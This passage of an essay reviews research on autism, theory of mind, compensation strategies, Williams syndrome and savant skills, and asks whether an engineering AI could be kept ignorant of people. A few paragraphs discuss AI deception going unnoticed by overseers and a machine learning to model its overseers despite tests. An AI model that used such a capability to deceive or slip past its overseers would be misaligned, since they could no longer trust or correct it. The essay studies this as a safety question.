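Other studies have found mixed results on whether autistic children are better than others at physical reasoning. Binnie and Williams (2003), in *Intuitive Psychology and Physics Among Children with Autism and Typically Developing Children*, found that autistic children were better at it and preferred physical explanations for new events. But *Naïve Theories of Biology, Physics, and Psychology in Children with ASD* (2021) found that autistic and non-autistic children did equally well in physics and biology. The autistic children did worse only on an indirect test of false belief.

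An influential result from 1986 has held up badly. Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked children to put sets of four pictures in order. Some sets showed a mechanical sequence, such as a rock rolling down a hill. Others depended on what a character believed, such as a girl who turns round to find her teddy bear gone. Autistic children were almost perfect on the mechanical sets and did poorly on the belief sets, while typically developing children showed the opposite pattern.

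Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, point out that typically developing children did strangely badly on the mechanical sequences, getting fewer than half right, although the original researchers considered these the simplest. Gernsbacher and Yergeau know of no published study that has replicated this result. Four teams also tried to replicate the finding that autistic children do worse on the stories about beliefs, and none succeeded. The original gap was 1.7 standard deviations, but the average gap across the replications was 0.04.

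Autistic people also do worse on average at some tasks that a talent for technical systems might help with. *Category learning in autistic individuals*, a meta-analysis of 50 reports, found that autistic people scored 0.55 standard deviations lower than non-autistic people at learning to sort things into categories. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of autistic people still score above the non-autistic average.

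Autistic people have done better than others on some tests of attention to detail, such as finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Baron-Cohen and colleagues accept that this might explain the boys' physics scores, since someone who notices every part of a mechanism can better predict how it will move. Attention to detail is useful to an engineer, but it is only a small part of technical ability.

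Most of these studies also leave out a large part of the autistic population. Baron-Cohen (2002) notes in *Is Asperger Syndrome Necessarily Viewed as a Disability?* that autistic people may have an IQ at any level. Researchers who want to isolate social difficulties usually recruit people of at least average intelligence, and online surveys exclude anyone who can't read and answer the questions. Gifted autistic engineers therefore belong to a part of the autistic population that researchers have studied far more than the rest.

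### Interest, self-description and jobs

Some of the evidence for technical strength in autism measures interest rather than ability. In *'Obsessions' in children with autism or Asperger syndrome*, researchers asked 92 parents about their children's strongest interests. As the researchers had predicted, children with autism or Asperger syndrome were more often interested in how things work, and less often in how people work, than children with Tourette syndrome. They took this as support for the idea that autism involves superior understanding of physics, but a child can be strongly interested in how things work without understanding them well.

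Interest can lead to skill. The 15 boys in the 2001 study were fascinated by subjects such as electricity, vehicles, machines and relativity. A boy who has spent years reading about machines and taking them apart may do well on a physics test because of that practice.

Questionnaires have reached far more people than the ability tests, but they have the same problem. Baron-Cohen's empathizing–systemizing theory describes people by how strongly they empathize, which means recognizing what other people think and feel and responding appropriately, and how strongly they systemize, which means being driven to analyze or build rule-based systems. Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences*, used short questionnaires that more than 670,000 people completed in connection with a British television documentary. Compared with others of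 the same sex, the 36,648 who reported an autism diagnosis scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on empathizing and 0.3 to 0.4 higher on systemizing.

These results are self-reported, and nobody checked whether people with high systemizing scores could repair or design anything. The documentary was called "Are you autistic?", so it may have attracted many undiagnosed viewers who suspected they were autistic, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

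*Does the Extreme Male Brain Hypothesis of Autism Apply More to Females* (Szakal and Crespi, 2026), a more recent meta-analysis of 34 studies, did find that autistic people's descriptions of themselves differ from other people's much more on empathizing than on systemizing. Autistic men scored 1.48 standard deviations lower than other men on empathizing but only 0.32 higher on systemizing, so about 37% of autistic men would score below the non-autistic male average on systemizing. For women, the differences were 1.87 and 0.68.

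Greenberg and colleagues also sorted people by the difference between their systemizing and empathizing scores. About 62% of autistic men and 50% of autistic women leaned toward systemizing, compared with 44% of other men and 27% of other women. The remaining half of the autistic women were balanced or leaned toward empathizing. The labels can also mislead because they depend only on the difference, so someone who is excellent with people but even better with systems counts as a systemizer.

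Ruzich, Allison and colleagues (2015), in *Sex and STEM Occupation Predict Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) Scores*, analyzed 450,394 people's online answers to a 50-point questionnaire on autistic traits. People with STEM jobs averaged 21.9 points and people in other named occupations averaged 18.9, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 in both groups. If you picked one person from each group at random, the STEM worker would have the higher score about 60% of the time. Diagnosed autistic people average about 35, so the typical STEM worker's score is much closer to the average for other occupations than to the average for autistic people.

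The questionnaire covers both social and non-social traits, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean weaker social ability. The job categories were also rough, and civil engineering was listed as non-STEM. The survey had no question about autism diagnoses.

In Greenberg's survey, autistic respondents were no more likely than anyone else to work in STEM. This counts against the stereotype, but employment is an imperfect measure of technical ability. Autistic people often have trouble getting and keeping jobs, so job figures may miss capable engineers who do badly in interviews.

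College students' choices of subject fit the stereotype better. *Barriers and enablers shaping autistic college students' pathways into advanced manufacturing careers* cites a finding that 34% of autistic college students choose STEM subjects, compared with a US average of 22.8%. *Disability Identification and Self-Efficacy among College Students on the Autism Spectrum* gives a higher figure, 40.8%, but its margin of error runs from 26% to 58%. However, in the US survey behind *Characteristics of Two-Year College Students on the Autism Spectrum*, 61% of young autistic adults had no education after high school. If 34% of the rest chose STEM, they would make up only about 13% of all young autistic adults.

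The family evidence is more suggestive. In a study of 1,000 families that Baron-Cohen and colleagues describe, fathers and grandfathers of autistic children were more than twice as likely to be engineers as those of children with other disabilities. This could mean some of the same genes affect both technical interests and autism, but the finding doesn't show that the engineers themselves were poor at understanding people.

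### How large the social difference is

Many autistic children and adults pass theory-of-mind tests. Gernsbacher and Yergeau are therefore clearly right to reject the strong claim, taught in much of psychology, that autistic people lack a theory of mind altogether. Failing the false-belief test also isn't specific to autism, since children who are deaf or blind, or who have Down syndrome or a language impairment, are more likely than others to fail it too.

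Language explains much of why autistic people do worse on false-belief tests. In some studies comparing autistic and non-autistic people, vocabulary predicted scores better than diagnosis did. The tests use spoken stories and questions, and autism often affects communication, so a child may fail because of the wording. Some defenders of the older view reply that autistic people who pass must have compensated by reasoning their way to the answers. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find it odd that people with communication difficulties would rely more on language than everyone else.

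Many of the founding studies were also tiny, with between 10 and 21 autistic participants. Small studies produce erratic results, and the most dramatic are often the ones that become famous. For the stories about white lies and irony (the Strange Stories), the original studies found a gap of 1.70 standard deviations, but more than a dozen replications averaged 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, gaps of different sizes mean the following:

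| Gap between group averages, in standard deviations | Autistic people above the non-autistic average | Chance that a random autistic person outscores a random non-autistic person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (replications) | 41% | 44% |
| 1.00 (for comparison) | 16% | 24% |
| 1.70 (original studies) | 4% | 12% |

With a gap of 0.23, a diagnosis is a very weak predictor of someone's test score. Even with a gap of 1.00, which most psychologists would call large, about one autistic person in six would score above the non-autistic average.

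By the usual 95% standard, the replications found a small difference of 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau treat this as a failure to replicate because their interval includes zero, but they use a 99.9% interval, which is much wider. Their figures imply a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.38, which excludes zero. The interval for the picture stories runs from a disadvantage of 0.69 to an advantage of 0.61, so a fairly large difference remains possible there.

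The tests they criticize agree poorly with one another and often fail to predict how people get on in daily life. If the tests are that unreliable, they also hide real differences between groups, so a small gap in scores is weak evidence that autistic and non-autistic people have nearly equal social ability.

The theory-of-mind account of autism is still disputed. The philosopher Travis LaCroix calls it pseudoscience in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2023). Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) describes the harm the account can do. Teachers and doctors who assume that autistic people lack empathy are less likely to trust what they say about themselves or to involve them in decisions about their own lives.

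Baron-Cohen's group replied in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?* that LaCroix ignores a very large number of meta-analyses. They read these as showing that autistic people on average have degrees of disability in theory of mind. This is much weaker than saying that autistic people are blind to other minds, and many autistic people could do as well as anyone else even if it is true.

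An average difference seems likely, but its size depends heavily on the test and on who takes it. Age also matters. In The Psychologist, Baron-Cohen put the delay in recognizing faux pas at about three years for children with Asperger syndrome and a normal IQ. Since a delay isn't a permanent inability, a gap found in nine-year-olds may shrink or disappear by adulthood.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

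Every comparison so far has treated non-autistic people's answers as the standard. For the 2001 Eyes test, the researchers kept only photographs on which most of the non-autistic children agreed, so an autistic child who read a face differently lost a point, whatever the person in the photograph was feeling.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world in very different ways. He calls this the double empathy problem. *The social self* explains that, on this view, the apparent social deficits of autistic people are mutual misunderstandings.

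Non-autistic people do misread autistic people. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which they were worse at recognizing emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones. But autistic observers were just as poor at recognizing autistic expressions. If the only problem were a mismatch between the two groups, the autistic observers should have done better with faces from their own group.

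A well-known test of Milton's account used a version of the children's game Telephone, in which one person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The original experiment had 72 participants, and its results were what the account predicts. Chains of autistic people passed on as many details as chains of non-autistic people. Chains that alternated between the two groups lost details faster, and people in them felt less rapport.

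*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger version run in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The researchers committed to their predictions and methods before collecting the data. The 311 participants formed chains of six and passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favored a model that left out the type of chain over one that included it, by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage.

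The autistic chains again did about as well overall as the non-autistic ones. They lost details of the fictional story slightly faster, but the researchers had not predicted this difference, and it only just reached statistical significance. Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains. Telling people whether their partners were autistic also tended to improve rapport. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the result may have changed because their participants were more varied, since differences in age, gender and ethnicity can also affect how people get on.

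The large study therefore supports only part of the double empathy account. It found that autistic adults can communicate effectively with one another, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure of communication. But it did not find the extra loss of information that the account predicts when autistic and non-autistic people talk to each other. All the participants could speak fluently, and their average IQ was high.

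Retelling a story is also a limited test of social ability. It depends on memory, clear speech and some sense of what the listener needs to hear, but the speaker doesn't have to work out what the listener secretly believes or how they will react to bad news. A chain of people could therefore score very well without using much theory of mind.

On the double empathy account, a machine that reasons very differently from people might predict its overseers badly because of that difference, even if nothing in it were broken. Its overseers would probably misread it too. They might mistake an honest but odd answer for deception, or overlook real deception because it didn't look like the human kind.

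### Williams syndrome as a mirror image

Williams syndrome is the usual candidate for a condition that may reverse the pattern suggested for autism, combining strong social ability with weak technical ability. It is a rare genetic condition in which one copy of chromosome 7 is missing a stretch of about 28 genes. People with it have an average IQ of around 65 and particular trouble with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with blocks. Many are unusually interested in other people, and researchers have described them as "hypersocial".

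*Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology* (Kamps, Julian and colleagues, 2017) compared 16 adults who had Williams syndrome with 16 children of the same mental age, whose average age was just under nine. In the physics task, participants watched a six-second video of an unstable tower of blocks and judged whether it would fall toward the red or the green side. In the social task, they watched a child playing with Lego and judged whether the child was alone or playing with a friend who was out of view.

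The adults with Williams syndrome got only about 58% of the towers right, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better than a group of four-year-olds and much worse than the nine-year-olds. In the social task, the adults did about as well as the nine-year-olds and clearly better than the four-year-olds. Fourteen of the 16 adults did worse at the physics task than at the social task, while 12 of the 16 nine-year-olds did better at physics.

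Kamps and colleagues think it unlikely that the adults failed to see the towers properly, because people with Williams syndrome perceive arrangements of objects about as well as others of their mental age. Trouble imagining how objects will move through space might still explain part of the result, but that hardly matters for the question here, since technical ability includes reasoning about space.

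The researchers call the results from autism and Williams syndrome an effective double dissociation, meaning that each condition impairs the ability the other spares. This counts against the idea that social problems are just harder versions of physical ones, because if they were, nobody should find the physical problems harder.

But these adults' social ability was "spared" only relative to their physical reasoning. They were 24 on average and did about as well as nine-year-olds on the social task. Both abilities were well below what is usual for their age, and their physical reasoning was much further below.

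The task also didn't test theory of mind in the usual sense. A child playing with someone looks up, pauses and smiles at the right moments, and an observer can notice this without working out what the child believes. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list children with Williams syndrome among the many groups more likely to fail false-belief tests. Other researchers have reported theory-of-mind scores in line with mental age, so the evidence is mixed.

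Sociability can therefore mislead, just as an autistic child's love of machines can. Someone who enjoys company and approaches strangers warmly may still have trouble working out what they want. Kamps and colleagues themselves consider it too simple to call the two conditions mirror images, partly because autistic people vary so much.

### How uneven a mind can be

The three adults and the 15 boys show that some people have much stronger technical than social ability, at least on the available tests. Williams syndrome suggests that the opposite imbalance is also possible. These profiles couldn't occur if a single general capacity set both abilities to the same level. The two abilities could still have a large shared component, because a person can be much better at one kind of problem and still use many of the same mental processes for both.

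The profiles are a much poorer guide to what is typical. Most autistic people are not gifted engineers, and only a minority of engineers are autistic. On average, autistic people seem to differ from others more in social communication than in technical skill, and the studies disagree about whether they have any general technical advantage.

They are also a poor model for a machine that knows almost nothing about people. Even on the Eyes test, the 15 boys averaged 12.6, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. They spoke a human language, lived with other people, and could recognize many thoughts and feelings. The mathematician had built a career that involved teachers, students and colleagues. No autistic person in these studies knew nearly as little about people as the system Hubinger proposes, so these cases can't show whether a mind that ignorant of people could still be an excellent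 engineer. They are better evidence on whether someone who finds social understanding difficult can learn it another way.

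## Whether general reasoning can replace social intuition

Byrnes's argument is stronger if people can learn to understand others the way they would learn to fix a car engine. The best human evidence on this comes from studies of compensation. These studies suggest that reasoning can help people a great deal in understanding others, but all the participants had spent years among other people.

### How researchers detect compensation

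Someone who has trouble telling jokes from lies could laugh whenever everyone else does, or could work out a rule that a literally untrue statement is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing and probably a lie if not. *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and counts only the rule as compensation, because it reaches the answer by a different mental route. Copying the laughter is camouflaging, a term for whatever autistic people do to blend in, such as dressing like their neighbors or avoiding tiring social events.

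Compensation can be shallow or deep. Shallow compensation means following fixed rules that produce good behavior in familiar situations. Byrnes's argument depends on deep compensation, which means reasoning flexibly enough to work out what people are thinking. This would count as real social ability, though achieved in an unusual way.

*Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Livingston and Happé, 2017) defines compensation as a mismatch between how people behave and how they do on tests of the underlying ability. The definition includes tests because behavior alone can't distinguish a successful compensator from anyone else.

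The 2018 study looked for this mismatch in 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15 who were autistic or had milder autistic traits. They came from a twin study of the general population, so the sample could include people who compensated well and had never seen a specialist. Each adolescent described four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks, and received a theory-of-mind score from 0 to 8. A trained observer also rated their social behavior in a standard one-to-one session.

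Of the 82 adolescents with low scores on the animations, 42 nevertheless showed fairly good social behavior. Livingston and colleagues call these high compensators and the other 40 low compensators. These were the two groups' averages:

| | Low compensators | High compensators |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal IQ | 84.1 | 92.7 |
| Nonverbal IQ | 89.2 | 97.5 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 74.8 | 83.5 |
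| Self-reported anxiety (out of 108) | 23.3 | 31.3 |

Parents also reported fewer social difficulties in the high compensators, so their good social behavior wasn't limited to the assessment session. The high compensators' overall IQ was about nine points higher on average. If you picked one adolescent from each group at random, the high compensator would have the higher IQ about 63% of the time, so IQ leaves much of the difference between the groups unexplained.

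The researchers concluded that verbal IQ was linked to compensation but nonverbal IQ was not. This would matter for an engineering machine, since nonverbal IQ is closer to technical ability. But the gaps were nearly the same, 8.6 points for verbal IQ and 8.3 for nonverbal IQ, and the nonverbal gap only just missed statistical significance, so the study doesn't show which of the two helps more.

The evidence for a special role is stronger for executive function. Among adolescents who did well on the animations, executive function was almost the same whether their social behavior was good or poor. It seems to matter mainly when theory of mind is weak, as you would expect if people used it to compensate.

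The definition of a low score is weak because it included any score at or below the median of a matched non-autistic group. By that definition, at least half of the non-autistic adolescents would have had "poor" theory of mind too. The high compensators averaged 2.7 against that median of 4, so many probably did have real difficulties, but others may just have done badly on a short test. The researchers also suggest that some of the participants' unaffected twins were compensating, because 29 of the 67 (43%) had low scores. That is no more than you would expect in any group of adolescents by this definition.

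The study also does not establish cause and effect. Livingston and colleagues acknowledge that adolescents who get on well with others may have more chances to learn the skills that IQ tests measure.

### Passing the test without the intuition

Researchers first proposed compensation to explain why some autistic children passed false-belief tests, such as the story of Sally and her marble, yet still struggled in everyday life. Happé (1995), in *The Role of Age and Verbal Ability in the Theory of Mind Task Performance*, pooled data from 70 autistic participants, 70 typically developing children and 34 people with intellectual disabilities. The typically developing children had a 50% chance of passing two false-belief tasks once their language reached the level of an average four-year-old, while the autistic participants needed the language of an average child of nine years and two months to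 have the same chance.

The participants with intellectual disabilities didn't need such advanced language to pass, so slow development in general doesn't explain the result. Autistic children may eventually have enough language to reason their way to an answer that other children find obvious. They could also develop the ordinary ability late, or have trouble with the wording of the question until their language improves. The pass rates fit all three explanations.

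Researchers then looked for a test that people couldn't pass by deliberate reasoning. The Sally story is an explicit task, because the tester asks what she will do. In an implicit task, the tester records something like eye movements without asking about beliefs. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* links the two kinds of task to a theory that people have two systems for understanding minds, one fast and automatic and the other slower and more effortful.

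The best-known implicit task with autistic adults dates from 2009. Participants watched a film in which a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes while an actor looked on. A phone rang and the actor turned away. The puppet then moved the ball to the other box, took it out again and left. When the actor turned back, an eye tracker recorded which box participants looked at, as a sign of where they expected her to reach.

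Of the 17 non-autistic adults, 13 looked first toward the box where the actor would wrongly expect the ball. Only 8 of the 19 adults with Asperger syndrome did, about as many as expected by chance. Yet all 19 passed the standard spoken false-belief tests. The researchers concluded that these adults had learned to reason about beliefs when asked, but didn't track them spontaneously.

This would be excellent evidence for compensation if the gaze task were reliable, but it doesn't seem to be. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, gave 119 non-autistic adults four such tasks, including the one with the puppet. In one version of the puppet film, the actor believes the ball is in the last box that held it, and participants looked at that box. In the other version, she believes it is in the earlier box, but they still looked at the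 last one. They may have looked where they last saw the ball, without considering the actor's beliefs.

Only one of the four tasks replicated the original result. In that task's film, the actress always turned toward the correct side just before the measurement began. After Kulke and colleagues removed this cue and another like it, participants no longer looked reliably to the correct side. These follow-up groups were small, so the original effect might be weak rather than absent. Scores on the four tasks were also uncorrelated. If ordinary adults don't reliably track false beliefs with their eyes, it means little that autistic adults don't either.

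Later studies are more encouraging. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that the gaze of 703 adults differed depending on whether someone else knew a fact. They left false beliefs for future work. Their result fits *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies*, which finds that the solid evidence for implicit theory of mind comes largely from tests about knowledge. Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism*, combined a gaze task with a reaction-time task and found that autistic adults differed on both, but the researchers planned for only 20 people in each group.

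*Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison. The researchers showed 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults films, including some in which the actor's belief was true. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference for either side, the non-autistic group averaged 0.19 in the main false-belief films and the autistic group 0.07. Only the non-autistic average was reliably above zero. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and autistic participants also tended to score lower when the actor's belief was true. So the study doesn't establish a specific problem with false beliefs.

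The same people also took an explicit test using the Strange Stories. The autistic group averaged 13.3 points out of 16 and the other group 13.6. If the autistic adults had to work out answers that came naturally to everyone else, they should have needed more time. They took about 7% longer to read the stories, but that difference could also be due to chance.

The equal scores are encouraging for autistic people, but they don't establish that compensation occurred. These adults, whose average IQ was about 120, may have rebuilt theory of mind through reasoning, or many of them may simply have had ordinary theory of mind. The gaze tests were supposed to distinguish between these explanations, but they can't yet.

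### What compensators do, and where it breaks down

The other way to find out whether people use a different route is to ask them. In *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019) did this with 136 adults. Of these, 58 had an autism diagnosis, 19 considered themselves autistic without a diagnosis, and 59 reported social difficulties but neither had a diagnosis nor considered themselves autistic.

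Many of their strategies were simple, such as making eye contact because it is expected, planning questions to ask, or borrowing phrases from films and television. Others were closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Some participants combined a gesture, a facial expression and the context to infer a state of mind. One woman described remembering small patterns in how each person behaved, then using them to guess what others who behaved the same way might be feeling. Such methods were hard at first but could become second nature.

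Most participants (94%) rated their strategies somewhat or extremely successful. That figure is probably too high for autistic people in general, because the participants had volunteered for a study about social strategies and were judging their own success. Someone who misreads other people may also misjudge how well a conversation went.

About two-thirds described limits that their strategies couldn't overcome. Fast conversations left too little time, and unexpected turns were especially hard. The strategies worked less well with new people, in groups, in loud or bright rooms, and when the person was stressed or distracted. One man thought he could make all the right choices "if I could choose offline with more time to reflect and from afar".

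Compensating can also be tiring and distressing. Among the participants with a diagnosis, 56% found their strategies tiring, compared with 29% of those who didn't consider themselves autistic. Some had no energy left after work to cook or clean, and some linked their strategies to depression and suicidal thoughts. In the adolescent study, the high compensators reported more anxiety, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their parents didn't report greater anxiety.

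Later research has tried to measure the strategies directly. In *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism*, Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2020) developed a checklist and gave it to 117 adults, 58 of them autistic. *Exploring life with autism*, a study protocol that reviews this work, reports that people with better executive function use more of these strategies, and that women seem to use them more than men. A checklist counts the strategies someone uses but doesn't measure how accurately they help that person understand what others think.

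### Practice, motivation and lasting gaps

This evidence may suggest that general reasoning can rebuild social skill, which is hopeful, or worrying for anyone who wants a machine to stay ignorant of people. Compensators say they notice regularities, form rules, test them on people and revise them, much as an engineer might study an unfamiliar machine. Some get good enough that clinicians don't notice their autism. In the 2019 survey, the adults with a diagnosis had received it at an average age of 30, and many said compensation had contributed to the delay.

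The more cautious reading is that reasoning can replace social intuition only with years of contact and strong motivation, and that some gaps remain. The survey supports each part. About 69% of participants said things had improved over their lives, while 43% described compensation as a continuing struggle (some said both). Most were highly motivated, and 92% mentioned wanting friends, fearing rejection or not wanting to hurt people. Many had started compensating young because of bullying or pressure to fit in, and kept going after repeated failures. They often didn't think a passing stranger was worth the effort.

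The cautious reading fits the human evidence better. But most of that evidence concerns how quickly and reliably people acquire social skill, and it does little to show that general reasoning can't produce that skill. A person who can do something given enough time may be slow rather than incapable. Byrnes needs only the weaker claim that a general learner can eventually acquire social skill.

A bigger problem for him is that everyone in these studies already had some social understanding. Even the low compensators averaged 2.2 out of 8 on the animations. The adults could also use their own feelings as a guide, and many said they understood other atypical minds better than neurotypical ones. If similarity helps, part of their success may come from being human, which a machine could not acquire by reasoning.

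### What a machine would share with human compensators

Several of the limits that compensators describe would hardly affect a fast machine. Suppose a person needs eight seconds to work through the rules for an ambiguous remark, but the conversation leaves only two. A machine that reasons a hundred times faster would finish in less than a tenth of a second. It also wouldn't get tired or lose track of its rules in a loud room. And if it communicates with its overseers in writing, it already has the time to reflect, from afar, that the man in the survey wished for.

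Executive function is a similar case. People who compensate for weak social intuition have to keep several rules in mind, choose between them and suppress the wrong response while listening. An engineering system that can follow a long plan and check it against many constraints probably has an ability that would serve the same purpose. If so, designers can't easily remove that ability, because the engineering depends on it too.

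However fast it is, a machine that knows only physics would still need information to replace the compensators' years of experience, such as a large body of human writing, recordings of people, or regular feedback from its overseers. A system trained on human text would start with much of this information and could skip the decades that a person needs.

A machine would also need a reason to use the information. Loneliness and bullying pushed many compensators to keep trying, and a machine presumably experiences neither. But some participants compensated for purely practical reasons, such as getting a job, without finding social contact rewarding. A machine whose task depends on what people do would also have a practical reason.

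For these reasons, restricting a machine's access to data about people is more promising than restricting its reasoning ability. A machine's social weakness would also be hard to verify. About half of the adolescents who did poorly on the animations behaved well with a real person, so a machine that scored low on a theory-of-mind test could still deal well with its overseers.

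## Whether savant skills amount to engineering ability

A savant skill only has to stand out against the person's other abilities. Treffert (2014) calls savants prodigious only if their skill would look like genius in someone without a disability. Older papers use the term "idiot savant", which dates from the 1880s, when "idiot" was a medical category.

Whether savants show that someone can be good at engineering without much general ability depends on what savants' skills consist of and how weak their other abilities are.

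### How common the skills are

Estimates of how many autistic people have such a skill range from about 10% to more than 70%. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, collected earlier estimates and added their own. The definitions vary a great deal:

| What counted | Source of information | Share of autistic people |
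|---|---|---|
| Any "special abilities" | Parents, by post | 10% |
| A current skill above both the person's own level and what is usual for their age | Parents, in an interview | 13% |
| An outstanding skill, or an exceptional score on part of an IQ test | Parents and IQ tests | 28.5% |
| A skill that is outstanding given the person's general functioning | Parents, by questionnaire | 42% |
| A current or past skill above both the person's own level and what is usual for their age | Parents, in an interview | 63% |
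| Reading or mathematics far out of line with general ability | Tests | 73% |

The 28.5% comes from a 2009 study of 137 people by Patricia Howlin and colleagues. An IQ subtest score counted as a skill if it was at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above the person's own average. About one person in six meets the first condition on any given subtest, so the skill could be fairly ordinary. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites the same study for a figure of up to 37%.

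The 13% and the 63% come from two groups, each of 254 autistic people, whose parents answered the same questions in a standard diagnostic interview. Meilleur and colleagues also counted skills that people had since lost, but only about 5% had lost all of theirs, so counting lost skills explains little of the gap. The rest may come from differences in who took part and how interviewers scored the answers.

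Parents and professionals also disagree about how many autistic children have exceptional skills. In a study of Australian schools for autistic children, parents reported an exceptional skill in 53% of the children, teachers in 21% and a clinical psychologist in 29% (Simply Psychology, *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*). An earlier report on the project put the share with a skill that would be remarkable in anyone at 11%, or eight children (Clark, Jung and colleagues, 2020, *Perceptions of exceptional skills in children with autism*). In a much larger collection of family data, parents reported at least one savant skill in 712 of 2,744 autistic children, or 26% (Daniel and Menashe, 2020, *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant*).

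Few of these skills are mechanical. In the survey behind the 42%, parents of 125 autistic people reported an outstanding memory in 28%, mathematical skill in 15%, and musical, artistic or reading skill in about 10% each. They reported an outstanding mechanical skill in only four people, or 3.2%. Parents can also misjudge mechanical skill. *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* describes a youth whose parents thought he was relatively good at copying Lego models, but who needed an adult's help every few steps.

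### How calendar calculation works

Calendar calculation, naming the weekday of any given date, is one of the best-known savant skills. It depends on a few regularities in the calendar.

Weekdays repeat every seven days, so the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month fall on the same weekday. Some months, such as March and November, start on the same weekday. From one year to the next, a date moves forward one weekday, or two if there is a 29 February in between. Over 28 years, a date usually moves forward 35 weekdays, 28 for the years and seven for the leap days. That is exactly five weeks, so the calendar repeats. The 28-year cycle breaks at years such as 1900, which had no 29 February, but a 400-year cycle always holds. Only 14 different calendars exist, because a year can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year.

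Suppose someone remembers that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday and wants the weekday of 18 September 1990:

1. From 1 March to 1 September is 184 days, or 26 weeks and two days, so 1 September 2015 was a Tuesday.
2. 15 September was therefore also a Tuesday, and 18 September 2015 was a Friday.
3. From 2015 to 2018, the date moves forward four weekdays, one for each year and one for the leap day in 2016. 18 September 2018 was therefore a Tuesday.
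4. The years 1990 and 2018 are 28 years apart, so 18 September 1990 was also a Tuesday.

Each step takes only simple arithmetic. Someone who had memorized the 14 calendars and which years use each one could skip the steps and recall the answer.

Savants who do calendar calculation usually can't explain their method (Jarrett, 2009, *Calendar calculating savants with autism*), so researchers have timed them instead. In *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, O'Connor and Hermelin tested eight savants in 1983 on dates from 1963 to 1993. The savants answered fastest for dates in 1983 and more slowly for years further away. The researchers concluded that memory alone couldn't explain the skill. The timing fits calculation outward from the present, but people also see the current year's calendar most often and may remember it best.

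Other evidence more clearly suggests that savants use rules. Some can handle dates beyond the range of any perpetual calendar they could have memorized. Hughes and colleagues also report that savants name the weekday of 1 November faster right after a question about 1 March, which falls on the same weekday, than after one about 1 September. This suggests that they use the match between months, although repeating any answer may be faster than giving a new one. However, a brain scan of one savant showed activity in circuits that people typically use to retrieve memories. Savants probably combine remembered dates with rules, in proportions that differ from person to person.

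Researchers disagree about how impressive this is. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* argues that calendar calculation looks much harder than it is. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes savants as creative masters of a system's laws, who can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name a weekday. Tests by the psychologist Richard Cowan, reported in the education magazine Tes, partly support both views. A professor matched the best savants on dates as late as the year 820,000 but struggled to list years with a particular feature, which the more able savants did easily.

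### Practice and measured intelligence

Ordinary people can learn the basics of calendar calculation quickly. Hughes and colleagues gave 58 adults about 35 minutes of online training in calendar rules for 2015, then tested them on 40 dates. Non-autistic adults got about 77% right, autistic adults with other savant skills 74%, and other autistic adults 58%. Guessing would give 14%. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. But the training covered only one year, and the researchers had excluded six people who scored worse than guessing.

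The savants had no initial advantage in accuracy, and they took nearly 18 seconds on the harder questions, compared with 12 for the other groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers more carefully. The savants may also have found the task harder, although the groups had done equally well at mental arithmetic beforehand.

In a separate questionnaire study, Hughes and colleagues compared 44 autistic savants with 36 other autistic adults. The savants reported more sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations, a stronger drive to analyze systems, more technical interests, and more worry about getting things just right. These results fit the idea that obsessive practice produces the skills. However, the researchers relied on participants' own reports of their skills, and the "technical/spatial" scale covered things like a fascination with numbers instead of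 testing ability.

The two groups described their social and communication skills as about equally weak. This counts against a theory that savants become talented because they pay less attention to people and so have more time and mental effort for practice. The results also don't suggest that having a savant skill reduces social ability.

The link between savant skills and IQ seems weak. O'Connor and Hermelin found no correlation between IQ and speed at calendar calculation, but they warned that their sample of eight people was too small to show that the two are independent. Clark and colleagues found that children with an intellectual disability were no more or less likely than others to have an exceptional skill. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which savants and other autistic people had similar intelligence.

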